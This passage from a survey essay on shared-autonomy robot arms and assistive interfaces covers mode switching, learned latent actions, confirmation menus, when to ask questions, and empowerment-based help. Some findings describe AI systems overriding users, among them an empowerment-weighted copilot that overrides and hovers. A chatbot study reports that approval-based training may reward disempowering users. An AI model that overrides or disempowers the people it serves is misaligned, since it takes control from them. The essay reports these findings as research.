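*LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search with a language model, GPT-4o. Each direction of its two-axis joystick can stand for three or four movements of a real robot arm. "Up", for example, can move the gripper forward, raise it, tilt it upward or open it. When the user pauses for 1.5 seconds, the program gives the model a description of the task, the arm's position and the objects around it. For each direction, the model estimates which movement the user is most likely to want, and the program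 assigns it. If the user has just made that movement, the program assigns the second most likely one instead, provided its probability is above 0.2. The user can correct any assignment with a button, and another language model turns the corrections into rules for next time.

Ten people aged 21 to 25 used the system to pour from a bottle and put a book on a shelf, three times each. Between the first and third attempts, the average number of manual mode changes fell from 7.5 to 3.9 for pouring and from 6.3 to 3.3 for the book. On the third attempt, a version that did not learn from corrections needed about twice as many, so practice alone cannot explain the fall. Tao and colleagues did not analyse completion times. Some participants still preferred to make every change themselves because they had memorised the sequence.

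A wrong guess in this system changes what the joystick will do but does not move the arm. A user who pushes the joystick before checking the screen can still make the robot do something unintended. During the first pouring task, the program wrongly assigned a joystick direction to opening or closing the gripper 3.7 times on average, and a user who missed such an error could drop the bottle.

### Point and Go

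Wang and colleagues left the mode changes to the user and redesigned the movements. On a standard arm, "forward" is a fixed direction, whichever way the gripper faces. With their method, *Point and Go*, pushing the joystick forward moves the gripper horizontally in the direction it is pointing. Pushing left or right swings the gripper to point in a new direction, and twisting the joystick raises or lowers it. The user can therefore move the gripper along a curve, as when pulling a door open, without changing mode.

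A second mode adjusts the gripper's orientation. The program keeps one of the gripper's axes level, so the same push always tilts the gripper the same way. The gripper matches the angle of the joystick, up to 45 degrees from its starting orientation, and returns there if the user lets go. To keep the new orientation, the user leaves the mode while still holding the joystick.

The 11 participants whose results with standard mode switching appeared earlier also did the same three tasks with Point and Go, with the order of the methods randomised. Point and Go cut their average time by 31%, to 76.8 seconds. They also made a third fewer mode changes, paused 41% less often and felt more in control. Point and Go used no camera, training data or estimate of the goal.

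The improvement was smaller for pouring cereal, where Point and Go did not significantly reduce mode changes. The gripper cannot slide directly sideways, which some participants found restrictive. All participants were in their twenties. Someone with an ordinary two-axis joystick would need another way to raise and lower the gripper.

### Two numbers for seven joints

A program can also learn the controls from examples, as Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*. An arm may have seven joints, but in most useful movements the joints move together in recognisable patterns. Suppose in every demonstration of pouring, the wrist turns two degrees for each degree the elbow bends. A single number z can then control both joints, with the elbow moving z degrees and the wrist 2z. This number, or a pair of them for a two-axis joystick,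 is called a *latent action*.

The program learns the pattern with an *autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks that compress data and reconstruct it. A caregiver guides the arm through some tasks by hand, or the user steers it through them with standard controls. The program records each movement a along with its context c, such as the position of the arm. The first network, the encoder, compresses the movement into two numbers, z. The second, the decoder φ, tries to reconstruct the movement from z and the context. Training adjusts both networks to make this total as small as possible:

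loss = ‖a − φ(z, c)‖² + λ × irregularity of z

The first term is the squared difference between the original movement and its reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises values of z that stray from a regular bell-shaped distribution. This discourages mappings in which a slight tilt of the joystick causes a sudden, large movement.

After training, the program no longer needs the encoder. The two joystick readings serve as z, and the decoder turns them into movements of all seven joints. Because the decoder also receives the context, the same joystick push can move a fork toward a block of tofu when the fork is far away and cut the tofu once the fork is there.

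The context is essential. In one simulation, the program had to learn to use a single number to move a five-jointed arm along a wavy line. Autoencoders that ignored the arm's position reconstructed its movements no better than a simple linear method. Autoencoders that were given the position had only 1% to 4% of the linear method's error.

Losey and colleagues trained a mapping for a simplified apple-pie recipe on less than seven minutes of demonstrations. Eleven people had to pour ingredients from containers, put an apple in a bowl and stir. They finished faster with one joystick and the learned mapping than with two joysticks and a mode button (p < 0.001). They also found the one-joystick system easier, but did not clearly prefer it.

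The results for harder movements are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues also tested a newer learned mapping, State-Conditioned Linear Maps, which likewise reduces the arm's movements to two numbers. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Task | Standard mode switching | Point and Go | Learned mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a banana | 106.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |
| Pour cereal | 135.9 | 107.0 | 145.8 |
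| Open a cabinet | 93.0 | 60.4 | 183.5 |

Compared with the standard method, the learned mapping halved the time for the banana task but nearly doubled it for the cabinet task. In the cereal task, participants often missed a crucial alignment and found it hard to correct. Wang and colleagues suspect that two numbers were too few for such a complex task.

The joystick may be unable to produce a movement that nobody demonstrated. In the pouring example, no value of z turns the wrist while keeping the elbow still. Losey and colleagues address this by letting the user go back to standard controls, record the new movement and retrain the program. They acknowledge that it is hard to know when the program has seen enough examples, and that learning a new movement may interfere with old ones. The user must also do the new task at least once with the controls that the learned mapping was supposed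 to replace.

The decoder also doesn't remove noise from the user's signal, so a shaky push becomes a shaky movement. Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, therefore combined the learned mapping with goal inference and blending. Their decoder also receives the probability of each goal. While the goal is uncertain, the joystick mostly controls where the arm goes. As one goal becomes likely, the joystick increasingly controls fine movements such as cutting. To keep the user from getting stuck at the wrong goal, training rewards mappings that still let the user steer toward each of the other goals.

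Two disabled men, one with two years' experience of assistive arms and the other with three, tested this combination. From home, they used an on-screen joystick and live video to prepare a dessert with a robot in the laboratory. Both took more than five minutes with controls modelled on their usual ones, and under two minutes with the combination. One found the joystick directions confusing at first but intuitive after a minute or two. The robot was also helping them toward its estimate of the goal, so it is unclear from their results how much the learned mapping would have helped on its own.

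### Correcting as little as possible

A machine can also leave a command alone unless it is bad enough to need changing. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had their program discard every action that it valued too far below the best one. From those that remained, it executed the action closest to the user's:

allowed actions: those with Q(a) ≥ (1 − τ) × Q(best action)

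executed action: the allowed action closest to the user's

Q(a) is the total reward the program expects after action a, shifted so that the worst available action scores zero. The tolerance τ ranges from 0, where the program always takes the best action, to 1, where it never interferes. Reddy and colleagues write the tolerance as α, but it is not the arbitration weight.

Take the earlier obstacle, which spans 10 degrees on each side of the centre line, and suppose the program scores five directions like this:

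| Direction | Q |
|---|---|
| 30° left | 8 |
| 15° left | 7 |
| 5° left | 0 |
| 15° right | 9 |
| 30° right | 10 |

The user steers 5 degrees left, which would hit the obstacle. With a tolerance of 0.3, an action needs a score of at least 7, so the program picks the closest one that qualifies, 15 degrees left, and the arm passes the obstacle on the side the user chose. If the user had steered 30 degrees left, the program would have changed nothing, and the arm would have avoided the crash that blending caused in the earlier example. But with a tolerance of 0.1, the threshold rises to 9, and the program sends the arm 15 degrees right, against the user's choice.

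Reddy and colleagues stayed close to the user's command because people steer by watching what each action does and adjusting the next one. If the machine keeps doing something else, they lose that feedback and their commands get worse.

The program learns Q by trial and error. Part of the reward is the same for everyone, such as a penalty for crashing, and part comes from the user, who may report only success or failure at the end. The program also receives the user's commands as input. Over many attempts, it can learn which commands tend to precede success in which situations, so it infers something about the goal without a list of possible goals. In tests, 12 people played a spacecraft-landing game and four flew a real four-rotor drone. The program's help made the pilots more successful and reduced crashes, but neither test involved an assistive device.

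Choosing rewards is difficult, and a badly chosen reward teaches the program to make the wrong corrections. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, avoid rewards by learning from demonstrations with a *diffusion model*, a neural network that turns random noise step by step into something resembling its training examples. Their program first adds some noise to the user's command:

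noisy command = √k × user's command + √(1 − k) × random noise

The network then removes the noise, which moves the command toward what the demonstrators did in similar situations. If k is 0.64, the noisy command is 0.8 times the user's command plus 0.6 times the noise, so it keeps much of what the user entered. If k is close to zero, it keeps almost none of that, and the result is a typical demonstrated action, whatever the user entered. The designer chooses how much noise to add, and adding more makes the result closer to the demonstrations but less faithful to the user's command.

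*FlashBack* (2025) points out that this method can push the command toward the wrong kind of action, because the network adds fresh noise at each step of the cleaning. If demonstrators passed an obstacle on both sides, for example, a user who steered left might end up going right. *FlashBack* also speeds up the correction with a second network trained to reproduce the first one's results in fewer steps.

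### Assumptions in the controls

Most of these methods bring back assumptions about what the user wants. Herlant and colleagues' program worked only if the goal was known, and Tao and colleagues' language model received a description of the task. A learned mapping makes the demonstrated movements easy and can make others impossible. If a caregiver demonstrates only eating and drinking, the user may have no way to push an unwanted plate aside. The decoder has no list of goals to check for omissions, so the user may discover one only when the arm can't do what they want.

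Advocates of direct control can reply that an assumption about how to move is less intrusive than one about where to go. With automatic mode switching, the arm still moves only when the user pushes the joystick. Losey and colleagues want small pushes to produce small movements under their learned mapping, and users can return to standard controls when the mapping fails. This argument is good for mode switching and reasonable for learned mappings, but weaker for minimal correction, which can replace a command while the user is giving it.

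The harder objection to answer is that steering is tiring. Even with Point and Go, young people without disabilities averaged more than seven mode changes and 31 pauses per trial. The decoder in the earlier example conveys 0.21 bits per signal, so the improved 16-bit route to a cup would still take about 75 signals, compared with eight for choosing one of three cups. In Muelling and colleagues' study, neither of the two participants with implanted electrodes could complete a single trial of the main task under direct control.

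Wang and colleagues partly answer this by noting that programs which infer the goal usually build on standard mode switching and share its faults, so better controls would help their users too. In Javdani and colleagues' feeding study, for example, easier steering would have made the long wait for blending to begin less of a burden. The controls are therefore worth improving whatever one thinks of goal inference.

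This approach does much less for people with the poorest signals. Losey and colleagues designed their mapping for continuous input, such as a joystick's, and Point and Go needs three such inputs at once. A person who can only press a switch every few seconds cannot provide them and would still have to build up each movement one press at a time.

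## The case for offering choices and asking for confirmation

Someone who can only press a switch every few seconds can still pick from a short list. If a screen offers four objects and then four actions for the chosen object, there are 16 possible commands, and picking one takes 4 bits. Steering to a cup in the earlier example took 16 bits, even with the improved route. Advocates of this approach therefore want the machine to propose actions and carry out the one the user chooses.

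The machine may still estimate the user's goal, but it uses the estimate only to write or order the list of choices. A wrong guess then does less harm, because the user can reject it before the robot arm moves.

### What, how and where

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NOIR 2.0*, describe a robot arm that a user commands through scalp electrodes. Each action, such as picking up a teapot, goes through the same steps:

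1. *Object.* A screen shows the table, and a program makes up to four objects flicker, each at its own rate. The user looks at one for ten seconds, and the decoder identifies it from the brain's response to the flicker.
2. *Skill.* The screen lists up to four skills, such as picking up or pouring. Each stands for imagining a movement of the left hand, the right hand or the legs, or for resting. The decoder classifies three seconds of brain activity.
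3. *Position.* By imagining the same movements, the user steers a cursor to the exact spot, such as the handle.
4. *Confirmation.* The user can reject any of these selections by clenching the jaw, which produces a strong muscle signal.
5. *Execution.* The robot carries out the skill without further steering.

During tasks, the decoder identified the object correctly 88% of the time and the skill 61% of the time. By the standard formula, that is about 1.28 bits for the object and 0.42 for the skill. If users couldn't reject errors, both selections would be right only 54% of the time, and a task of five skills would succeed less than once in 20 attempts. The system recognised every jaw clench, so users could reject an error and try again. At 61% accuracy, selecting a skill takes 1.6 tries on average.

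The process is slow. Three healthy participants used the first version of the system, presented in *NOIR* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2023), to complete 15 tabletop tasks, and one of them did five more. The tasks took between 3 and 43 minutes, and the user's part took more than half the time in every one. One healthy participant using NOIR 2.0 averaged 8.3 minutes on three of the tasks, compared with 14.7 for the first three participants.

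Kim and colleagues then tried to save the user some selections. They gave GPT-4o images from one earlier run of the task, and it proposed the object and skill that had come next in that run. Its proposals were right 83% of the time, but the average task time fell only to 8.0 minutes, and the time for pouring tea rose from 8.9 minutes to 12.6. With one person and three tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance.

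### Gaze and imagined movement

*An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) uses eye tracking to select objects, which is faster than having the user stare at a flickering object for ten seconds. The user wears a headset that overlays text on a view of the real room. When the user looks at an object for three seconds, the headset selects it and shows two options, "Place" on the left and "Use" on the right. The user imagines pushing with the left arm for "Place" or pulling with the right for "Use". Once the decoder has produced the same output three times in a row, the headset displays the command for five seconds. If the user looks away during that time, the system switches to the other command. A *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements,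 then carries out the command.

Eighteen healthy participants had the robot bring them a mug and put it in a rack, put a spoon in a drawer, and put a plate of food in an oven. Everyone completed all three tasks, although two people had to repeat a command after the robot failed to place the mug. The tasks took an average of 112 to 132 seconds, of which the robot's actions took 39 to 46 seconds and the rest was spent choosing, confirming and waiting. The decoder's accuracy averaged 70% in a test after training. It rose to 86% during the tasks because the system waited for repeated answers and participants could correct errors by looking away.

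Both systems use a dependable muscle signal to make up for a weak brain signal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking could have handled all the choices in their system, but they kept the brain signal to spread the work over two kinds of input. A person who can reliably clench their jaw could use the clench as a switch for the whole menu. If a program highlighted four objects in turn for two seconds each, a clench could select any of them within eight seconds, faster than the flicker method and with fewer errors. People with no reliable muscle signal left need a brain signal most, but they would have to confirm their choices with the same weak signal they used to make them.

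### Models that write the list

Engineers used to set the list of options in advance. A *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text and produces text, can write a new list for each scene.

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-armed mobile robot that asks the user for confirmation before it acts on its own. The user steers the robot with a six-axis hand controller while GPT-4o lists what the user might be about to do, such as picking up an apple. A second step compares the list with the robot's recent movements and selects the most likely item. The program runs this step several times in parallel, and a voice proposes the action only if enough of the answers agree. The user accepts or refuses with a key. If the user accepts, the robot performs one of eight ready-made skills; otherwise the user goes on steering.

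Thirteen able-bodied participants tried Casper and three other methods on tasks with two to five steps, such as fetching a jar of pasta and pouring it into a container of their choice.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Casper | 88.9% | 218.5 s |
| Steering throughout | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| Goal inference from distance | 40.3% | 248.0 s |
| Goal inference from distance, updated by Bayes' rule | 45.0% | 253.1 s |

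Both simpler inference methods did much worse than no assistance, even though Casper supplied the skill and they only had to identify the object. They tended to choose whatever the gripper was approaching. In a separate test on recorded movements, this led to a prediction that the user wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener. GPT-4o's general knowledge rules out such options, which makes a short list much more useful. Some participants still found Casper slow, and one complained that a failed skill could leave the robot in a position that made it harder to steer.

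Casper proposes one step at a time, but a robot cannot infer where to put an apple just from the fact that someone is picking it up. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to describe both the current action and the wider goal, such as "put the apple on the plate". The model writes these descriptions freely instead of choosing them from a list. The operator begins the task by hand, reads the predicted goal and approves it before the robot takes over.

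On 550 test recordings, the model's predicted goals scored 0.82 for similarity in meaning to the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.55 and GPT-4o 0.47. Jia and colleagues then tried the model on five real tasks, five times each. With it, operators spent 39.8% less time steering than with GPT-5.6 Luna and 34.6% less than with GPT-4o. They steered with a motion-tracking glove, which requires the user to be able to move a hand.

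These predictions depend mostly on the scene and on what the robot has already done, and less on the operator's movements. The model scored 0.78 for the goal at the start of an action, before any of its movement was visible, and this rose only to 0.85 near the end. If two goals are equally plausible in a scene, the operator's approval may be the only way to decide between them. The model also has no calibrated measure of confidence that a program could use to decide when to ask.

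The robot in *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) requests help with the movement instead of the goal. The user says aloud what the robot should do, and a vision-language-action model moves the arm toward the object. Such models often fail when the gripper has to grasp, insert or release something. Assistron therefore hands control to the user when an image from the wrist camera suggests that contact is near and the model is about to open or close the gripper. The user then guides the gripper with a joystick, and the model adapts its movement to those commands.

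Seventeen able-bodied novices used Assistron to rearrange objects on a table. They completed 91.3% of the subtasks with it, compared with 96.3% with a joystick alone and 13.7% when the model acted on spoken commands alone. Assistron took slightly longer than the joystick (325 seconds versus 306), but participants gave input for only about 183 of those 325 seconds (56.5%). They found it less work than the joystick but trusted it less.

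Many disabled users would need the opposite division of labour. Muelling and colleagues' program, for example, helped with grasping and holding, which Assistron gives back to the user. Assistron also needs clear speech. The results for Casper and Assistron show that people with good hand control can steer less, but neither study tested anyone whose signals were scarce.

### When a question is worth asking

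Questions take time, so a machine that always asks can be as tiresome as one that never does. Suppose that sending the arm to the wrong one of the three cups costs 30 seconds, and that a question costs 5 seconds and settles which cup the user wants. If the likeliest cup has probability p, setting off without asking costs an average of 30 × (1 − p) seconds. Asking pays when this is more than 5:

30 × (1 − p) > 5, so p < 1 − 5/30 = 0.83

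| Signals so far | Probability of likeliest cup | Average cost of setting off | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 20 s | ask |
| A | 0.60 | 12 s | ask |
| A, A | 0.82 | 5.5 s | ask, by a small margin |
| A, A, B | 0.69 | 9.2 s | ask |
| A, A, A | 0.93 | 2.1 s | set off |

The confidence a machine needs to act without asking rises with the harm a mistake could do. If the wrong movement could spill a hot drink, and the spill would be as bad as losing five minutes, the machine should ask unless it is at least 98% sure.

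So far the answer has been perfectly reliable, but the user may have to give it through the same poor signals. Suppose the machine reads the answer correctly with probability r and then acts on it. The question now costs 5 seconds plus an average of 30 × (1 − r) for misread answers, so asking pays only if

p < r − 5/30

If r is 0.9, the threshold drops to 0.73, and the arm should set off after "A, A". With the decoder from the earlier example, which is right 60% of the time, the threshold is 0.43. The machine should ask once at the start and go to whichever cup the answer indicates, even though it will be wrong four times in ten, because another question would take more time than it saved. Asking therefore helps least when the signals are worst, unless the user can answer with a more reliable signal, such as a jaw clench. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) similarly criticizes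 earlier methods for deciding when to ask mainly from the robot's own uncertainty, competence or risk and neglecting how useful a particular user's help will be at that point.

Tiredness also lowers the threshold. If a tired user minds a question as much as a ten-second delay, the threshold for reliable answers falls from 0.83 to 0.67, and the arm should start moving after "A, A, B".

Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, tried to measure how much a feeding robot's questions burden its users. They sent questions from a simulated robot to 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists imitating such limitations and 89 other people, often while the participants were busy with another task. The participants rated how demanding each question was, and the team trained a model to predict these ratings from the questions a person had recently received.

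Their robot can pick up food in six ways, and it asks which to use when

optimistic estimate for second-best way − pessimistic estimate for best way > w × predicted workload

The estimates are chances of success, and w is the weight given to workload. Suppose the best way has an estimated chance of 0.7 and the second-best 0.6, each give or take 0.2. The left side is the top of the second-best way's range minus the bottom of the best way's range, or 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With w at 0.5, the robot asks if the predicted workload is 0.4 but not if it is 0.7.

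Nineteen people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, tried a robot that sometimes asked them how to pick up banana, carrot and melon. It was 26% more successful than a robot that never asked, and it increased their workload 47% less than one that always asked. Most of its questions were about the banana, which is soft and hard to pick up. Participants answered by speaking, and the method assumes that they know the best way to pick up each food, so the study does not test noisy answers.

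In a simulation by the same team, the robot succeeded less often when it asked fewer questions to spare users effort. When it used workload predictions based on people without mobility limitations, it asked questions about 87% of foods and averaged 67% success per attempt. With predictions based on the disabled participants and the therapists, who had found the questions slightly more demanding, it asked about only 33% of foods. Its success fell to 34%, slightly above the 29% of a robot that never asked. However, the participant with multiple sclerosis rated the workload as low whichever method the robot used. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this person was used to asking for help. Letting users set how often the robot asks might serve them better.

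### Suggestions the user can ignore

A machine can also make suggestions that need no reply. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) proved a limit on how many of these a user will have to turn down. In their model, the assistant offers a suggestion, such as a shortcut to a computer folder, before each of the user's steps. The user accepts any suggestion that helps and otherwise takes their own step, with no extra effort.

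The assistant keeps track of the goals that fit everything the user has done so far and always suggests the step that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities. Each refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the suggested step suited half or more, the refusal rules out all the goals it suited. If it suited less than half, so did the step the user took instead, because the assistant had suggested the most widely suitable one, and only goals that fit the user's step remain.

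After n refusals, the remaining goals therefore have a total prior probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The user's real goal is always among them, so

P(goal) ≤ 1/2ⁿ, which means n ≤ log₂(1/P(goal))

With 100 equally likely goals, the user never has to refuse more than six suggestions. If the assistant gave the user's goal a prior probability of one in a thousand, the limit is nine. The average number of refusals is at most the *entropy* of the goals, the number of bits needed to resolve the uncertainty about them.

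The proof relies on the user taking a sensible step after each refusal, which helps narrow down the goals. Someone who can only answer "no" reveals much less, and might have to refuse 99 goals if a program offered 100 one at a time. Asking about groups of goals, such as everything on the left half of the table, would be better, because seven reliable yes-or-no answers can identify one goal in 100. The model also assigns no penalty to refusals, but a switch user may have to press the switch for each one.

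### Limits of the list

Users can choose only from a list that someone else writes. Casper instructs the model that selects an item, "You should only choose from the list of task choices provided!" Its instructions for writing the list exclude tasks the robot has already done. That makes sense for fetching a jar, but a user who has put down a cup may find no option for another sip. The program in NOIR 2.0 assumes that the user wants to do the task as it was done before. Jia and colleagues' model can name any goal, but they trained their robot on at least 100 demonstrations of each test task, and it may not be able to carry out the goal the model names. Suggested sentences in communication aids restrict users similarly.

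The obvious remedy is a "none of these" option, which requires little extra information from the user. If the user needs it one time in 20, choosing between three equally likely cups and "none of these" takes 1.79 bits instead of 1.58. The augmented-reality system lacks this option when it displays a "Use" command. Looking away triggers "Place", so the user cannot reject both at that point. It is harder to decide what the system should do after the user chooses "none of these". Casper gives control back to the user, which helps only someone who can steer. A switch user needs further pages of options and, as a last resort, a way to spell out a request.

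A system can offer more pages of options without needing more kinds of signal from the user. In *Brain-Language-Action (BLA) Models*, Plashchinsky (2026) used written instructions to change what four imagined movements meant, so that they could cover seven drone actions. On recorded brain activity, the model got 90% of its outputs right, but a model that always gave the neutral output would get 71% right, because each action consists of three outputs and most of them are neutral.

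Users can also get into the habit of confirming proposals without checking them. If 83 of every 100 proposals are right, as in NOIR 2.0, these users will accept the 17 wrong ones too. Researchers could test for this by inserting wrong proposals and counting how often users accept them.

The risk depends partly on how the system treats a lack of response. Casper acts only after a key press, whereas the augmented-reality system acts unless the user looks away within five seconds. If 83 of 100 proposals are right, approving the right ones takes 83 signals, while stopping the wrong ones takes 17. Acting unless stopped is much easier on someone who can send few signals, but it treats a distracted or exhausted person as having agreed. It seems reasonable for actions that are easy to undo, such as moving toward a cup, but not for pouring hot tea.

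Choosing from even a well-designed list requires signals from the user. In NOIR 2.0, pouring tea without the learned proposals took 8.9 minutes, and the user spent 6.6 of those minutes choosing. Advocates can fairly reply that many of these users could not pour the tea by steering at all. Each choice can also cover more, so that the user approves "make tea" once instead of selecting an object, a skill and a position for every movement. But a single approval leaves the machine to decide which cup to use, how full to pour it and whether to add milk, and asking the user about those details brings back the questions that the single approval was meant to avoid.

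## The case for helping without guessing the goal

A robot can be useful without knowing what the user wants. Suppose boxes block the way to three cups. A robot that guesses the user wants cup A may clear a path to it by pushing a box in front of cup C, which leaves a user who wanted cup C worse off than before. If the robot clears a path to all three, the user can take whichever cup they like. Hindsight optimization also helps before the goal is clear, but it needs a list of possible goals with a probability for each. Advocates of helping without guessing the goal want the machine to keep as many outcomes as possible within the user's reach, whether or not anyone has listed them.

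Helping without guessing the goal also leaves the user as the one who acts. *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end or move the objects aside. If it moves the objects, the person can also turn back or stop halfway.

### Empowerment in bits

To pursue this aim, a program needs a number for how much is within the user's reach. The usual choice is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the future state of the world:

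empowerment(s) = max over ways of acting of I(A; S′ | s)

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here s is the present situation, A is the person's next few actions, S′ is the situation after them, and H is entropy. The first term measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures how uncertain they remain once the actions are known. The difference is the part of the variation that the person's actions control.

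If each action always has the same result, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. A user whose robot hand can reach only two cups has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. If the robot moves some boxes and brings eight objects within reach, the user has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Opening a second door to the same room, or a door too small for the person, adds nothing because it creates no new outcome for the user.

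Empowerment is also zero when outcomes vary but the user can't influence them. For example, if the hand ends up at one of eight objects at random, whatever the user does, both terms are 3 bits and cancel out. If the user can choose between two cups but the hand goes to the wrong cup 10% of the time, empowerment is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits.

### A bonus for keeping options open

Du and colleagues trained their assistant by trial and error, with this reward:

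reward = general reward + c × user's empowerment

The general reward covers things like avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the second term. In Du and colleagues' first test, a simulated person on a grid was trapped by blocks too heavy to move. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know which square the person wanted to reach. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and counting the distinct arrangements that resulted. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with a program that inferred the goal from the person's moves. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and the average number of steps in successful trials.

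| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on the square the simulated person wanted. The person then waited beside it until the trial ran out of time, which gave the assistant no further evidence. A real user would probably complain or keep pushing, so the experiment may exaggerate how badly goal inference fails. Even so, it supports the argument that goal inference is faster with a short, correct list of goals and unreliable with a long or wrong one.

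Counting outcomes does not work for an arm or a vehicle that moves continuously, because no two final positions are exactly alike. Calculating empowerment properly was also too slow for training with a live user. Du and colleagues therefore simulated ten random sequences of actions from the current state and used the variance of the final positions as a faster substitute. This measure cannot separate variation that the user causes from variation due to chance, so a gusty wind would raise a drone's score even if its pilot had gained no control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assumes noise is low and equally strong everywhere.

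Twenty people then played the spacecraft-landing game from the earlier study of minimal correction. Each played 50 rounds with an ordinary minimal-correction copilot and 50 with one that also received the empowerment bonus. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They did not feel significantly more in control, and their comments suggest that the bonus made the craft steadier but somewhat reduced their control over the side thrusters.

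The most relevant result for people with noisy signals comes from a simulated pilot that chose the wrong action 30% of the time. It landed in 12% of attempts on its own, 9% with the ordinary copilot and 31% with the bonus. Another simulated pilot, which tended to repeat its last action, did no better with the bonus.

Both copilots still earned a reward for landing at the right site, which they could not see and could infer only from the pilot's last 20 commands. The weight on empowerment, c, was just 0.001. When it was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. The study therefore supports empowerment much more as a small addition to goal-directed help than as a replacement for it.

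### Counting only the influence people use

A user may be able to reach eight objects but only ever want two of them. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore measure the influence of the actions a person actually takes, which they call *effective empowerment*. If the user goes for each of the two objects half the time, empowerment is 3 bits but effective empowerment is 1. The assistant maximizes the total over time:

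effective empowerment = average of Σ γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

The user's action at time t is aₜ, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The discount γ, slightly below 1, gives less weight to the distant future.

The information term is the average of a logarithm:

log₂ [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

Suppose the hand ends up at the left cup in 80% of cases after a push to the left, but in 40% of cases overall. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the push carried 1 bit of information about that outcome. If the hand ended up there in 40% of cases with or without the push, the ratio would be 1 and the push would carry 0 bits.

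Myers and colleagues estimate this ratio with *successor representations*, lists of numbers that encode which states are likely to follow. They train neural networks to match each recorded moment with the state that came later, rather than with states that followed other moments. One network receives the user's action and another does not. The difference between their scores estimates the logarithm of the ratio, up to a constant, and serves as the assistant's reward. The program does not have to simulate the future or model the user's aims.

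On the block-moving grid, this method did about as well in the end as Du and colleagues' when there were two blocks, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tried it in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The other cook was a program that imitated recorded human players. These are the average scores:

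| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, the assistant waited for the other cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. No real person took part in these tests.

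### Language models that stop at a decision

Programming assistants often write a long passage of code that starts well and then goes off in a direction the programmer did not want. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained language models to write only the predictable part. For each training example, they took a program and kept the longest continuation that satisfied

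−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

where another language model supplied the probability. Take someone who has typed "Thank you very". If "much" has a probability of 0.95, "for" then has 0.9 and "your" has 0.4, the running product is 0.95, 0.86 and 0.34. With η at 0.32, the product has to stay above 0.8, so the continuation ends after "for". The assistant learns to leave the next word to the user, because that is where the user's choice makes a difference.

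The reasoning here is related to that for clearing boxes off a table, though the tasks look different. Predictable words carry little information about what comes next, so the user gives up little influence by not writing them. For a person who has to press a switch several times per letter, skipping these words would also save presses for the words that matter. The method predicts what the user will write, but it is meant to stop before it has to guess.

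Ellis and colleagues had 18 programmers work on a problem with their trained assistant and with an untrained one, without telling them which was which. Of these, 78% preferred the trained assistant (p = 0.015). The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they accepted. Its suggestions were about half as long, so some of the preference may be for brevity. But in simulated tests, where a language model played the programmer, the trained assistant led to more correct programs than assistants that wrote short passages of fixed length.

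Users' preference for an assistant is weak evidence that it leaves them in control. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. If developers train assistants on approval alone, they may reward disempowering users, the opposite of what Ellis and colleagues wanted.

### Influence over things nobody wants

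Empowerment treats every distinct outcome alike, including outcomes no one would choose. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that a machine can maximize empowerment and still leave the user unable to achieve anything they want. In their example, the user has three moves, and a robot can unlock either seven toggles that do nothing useful or the way to four goals.

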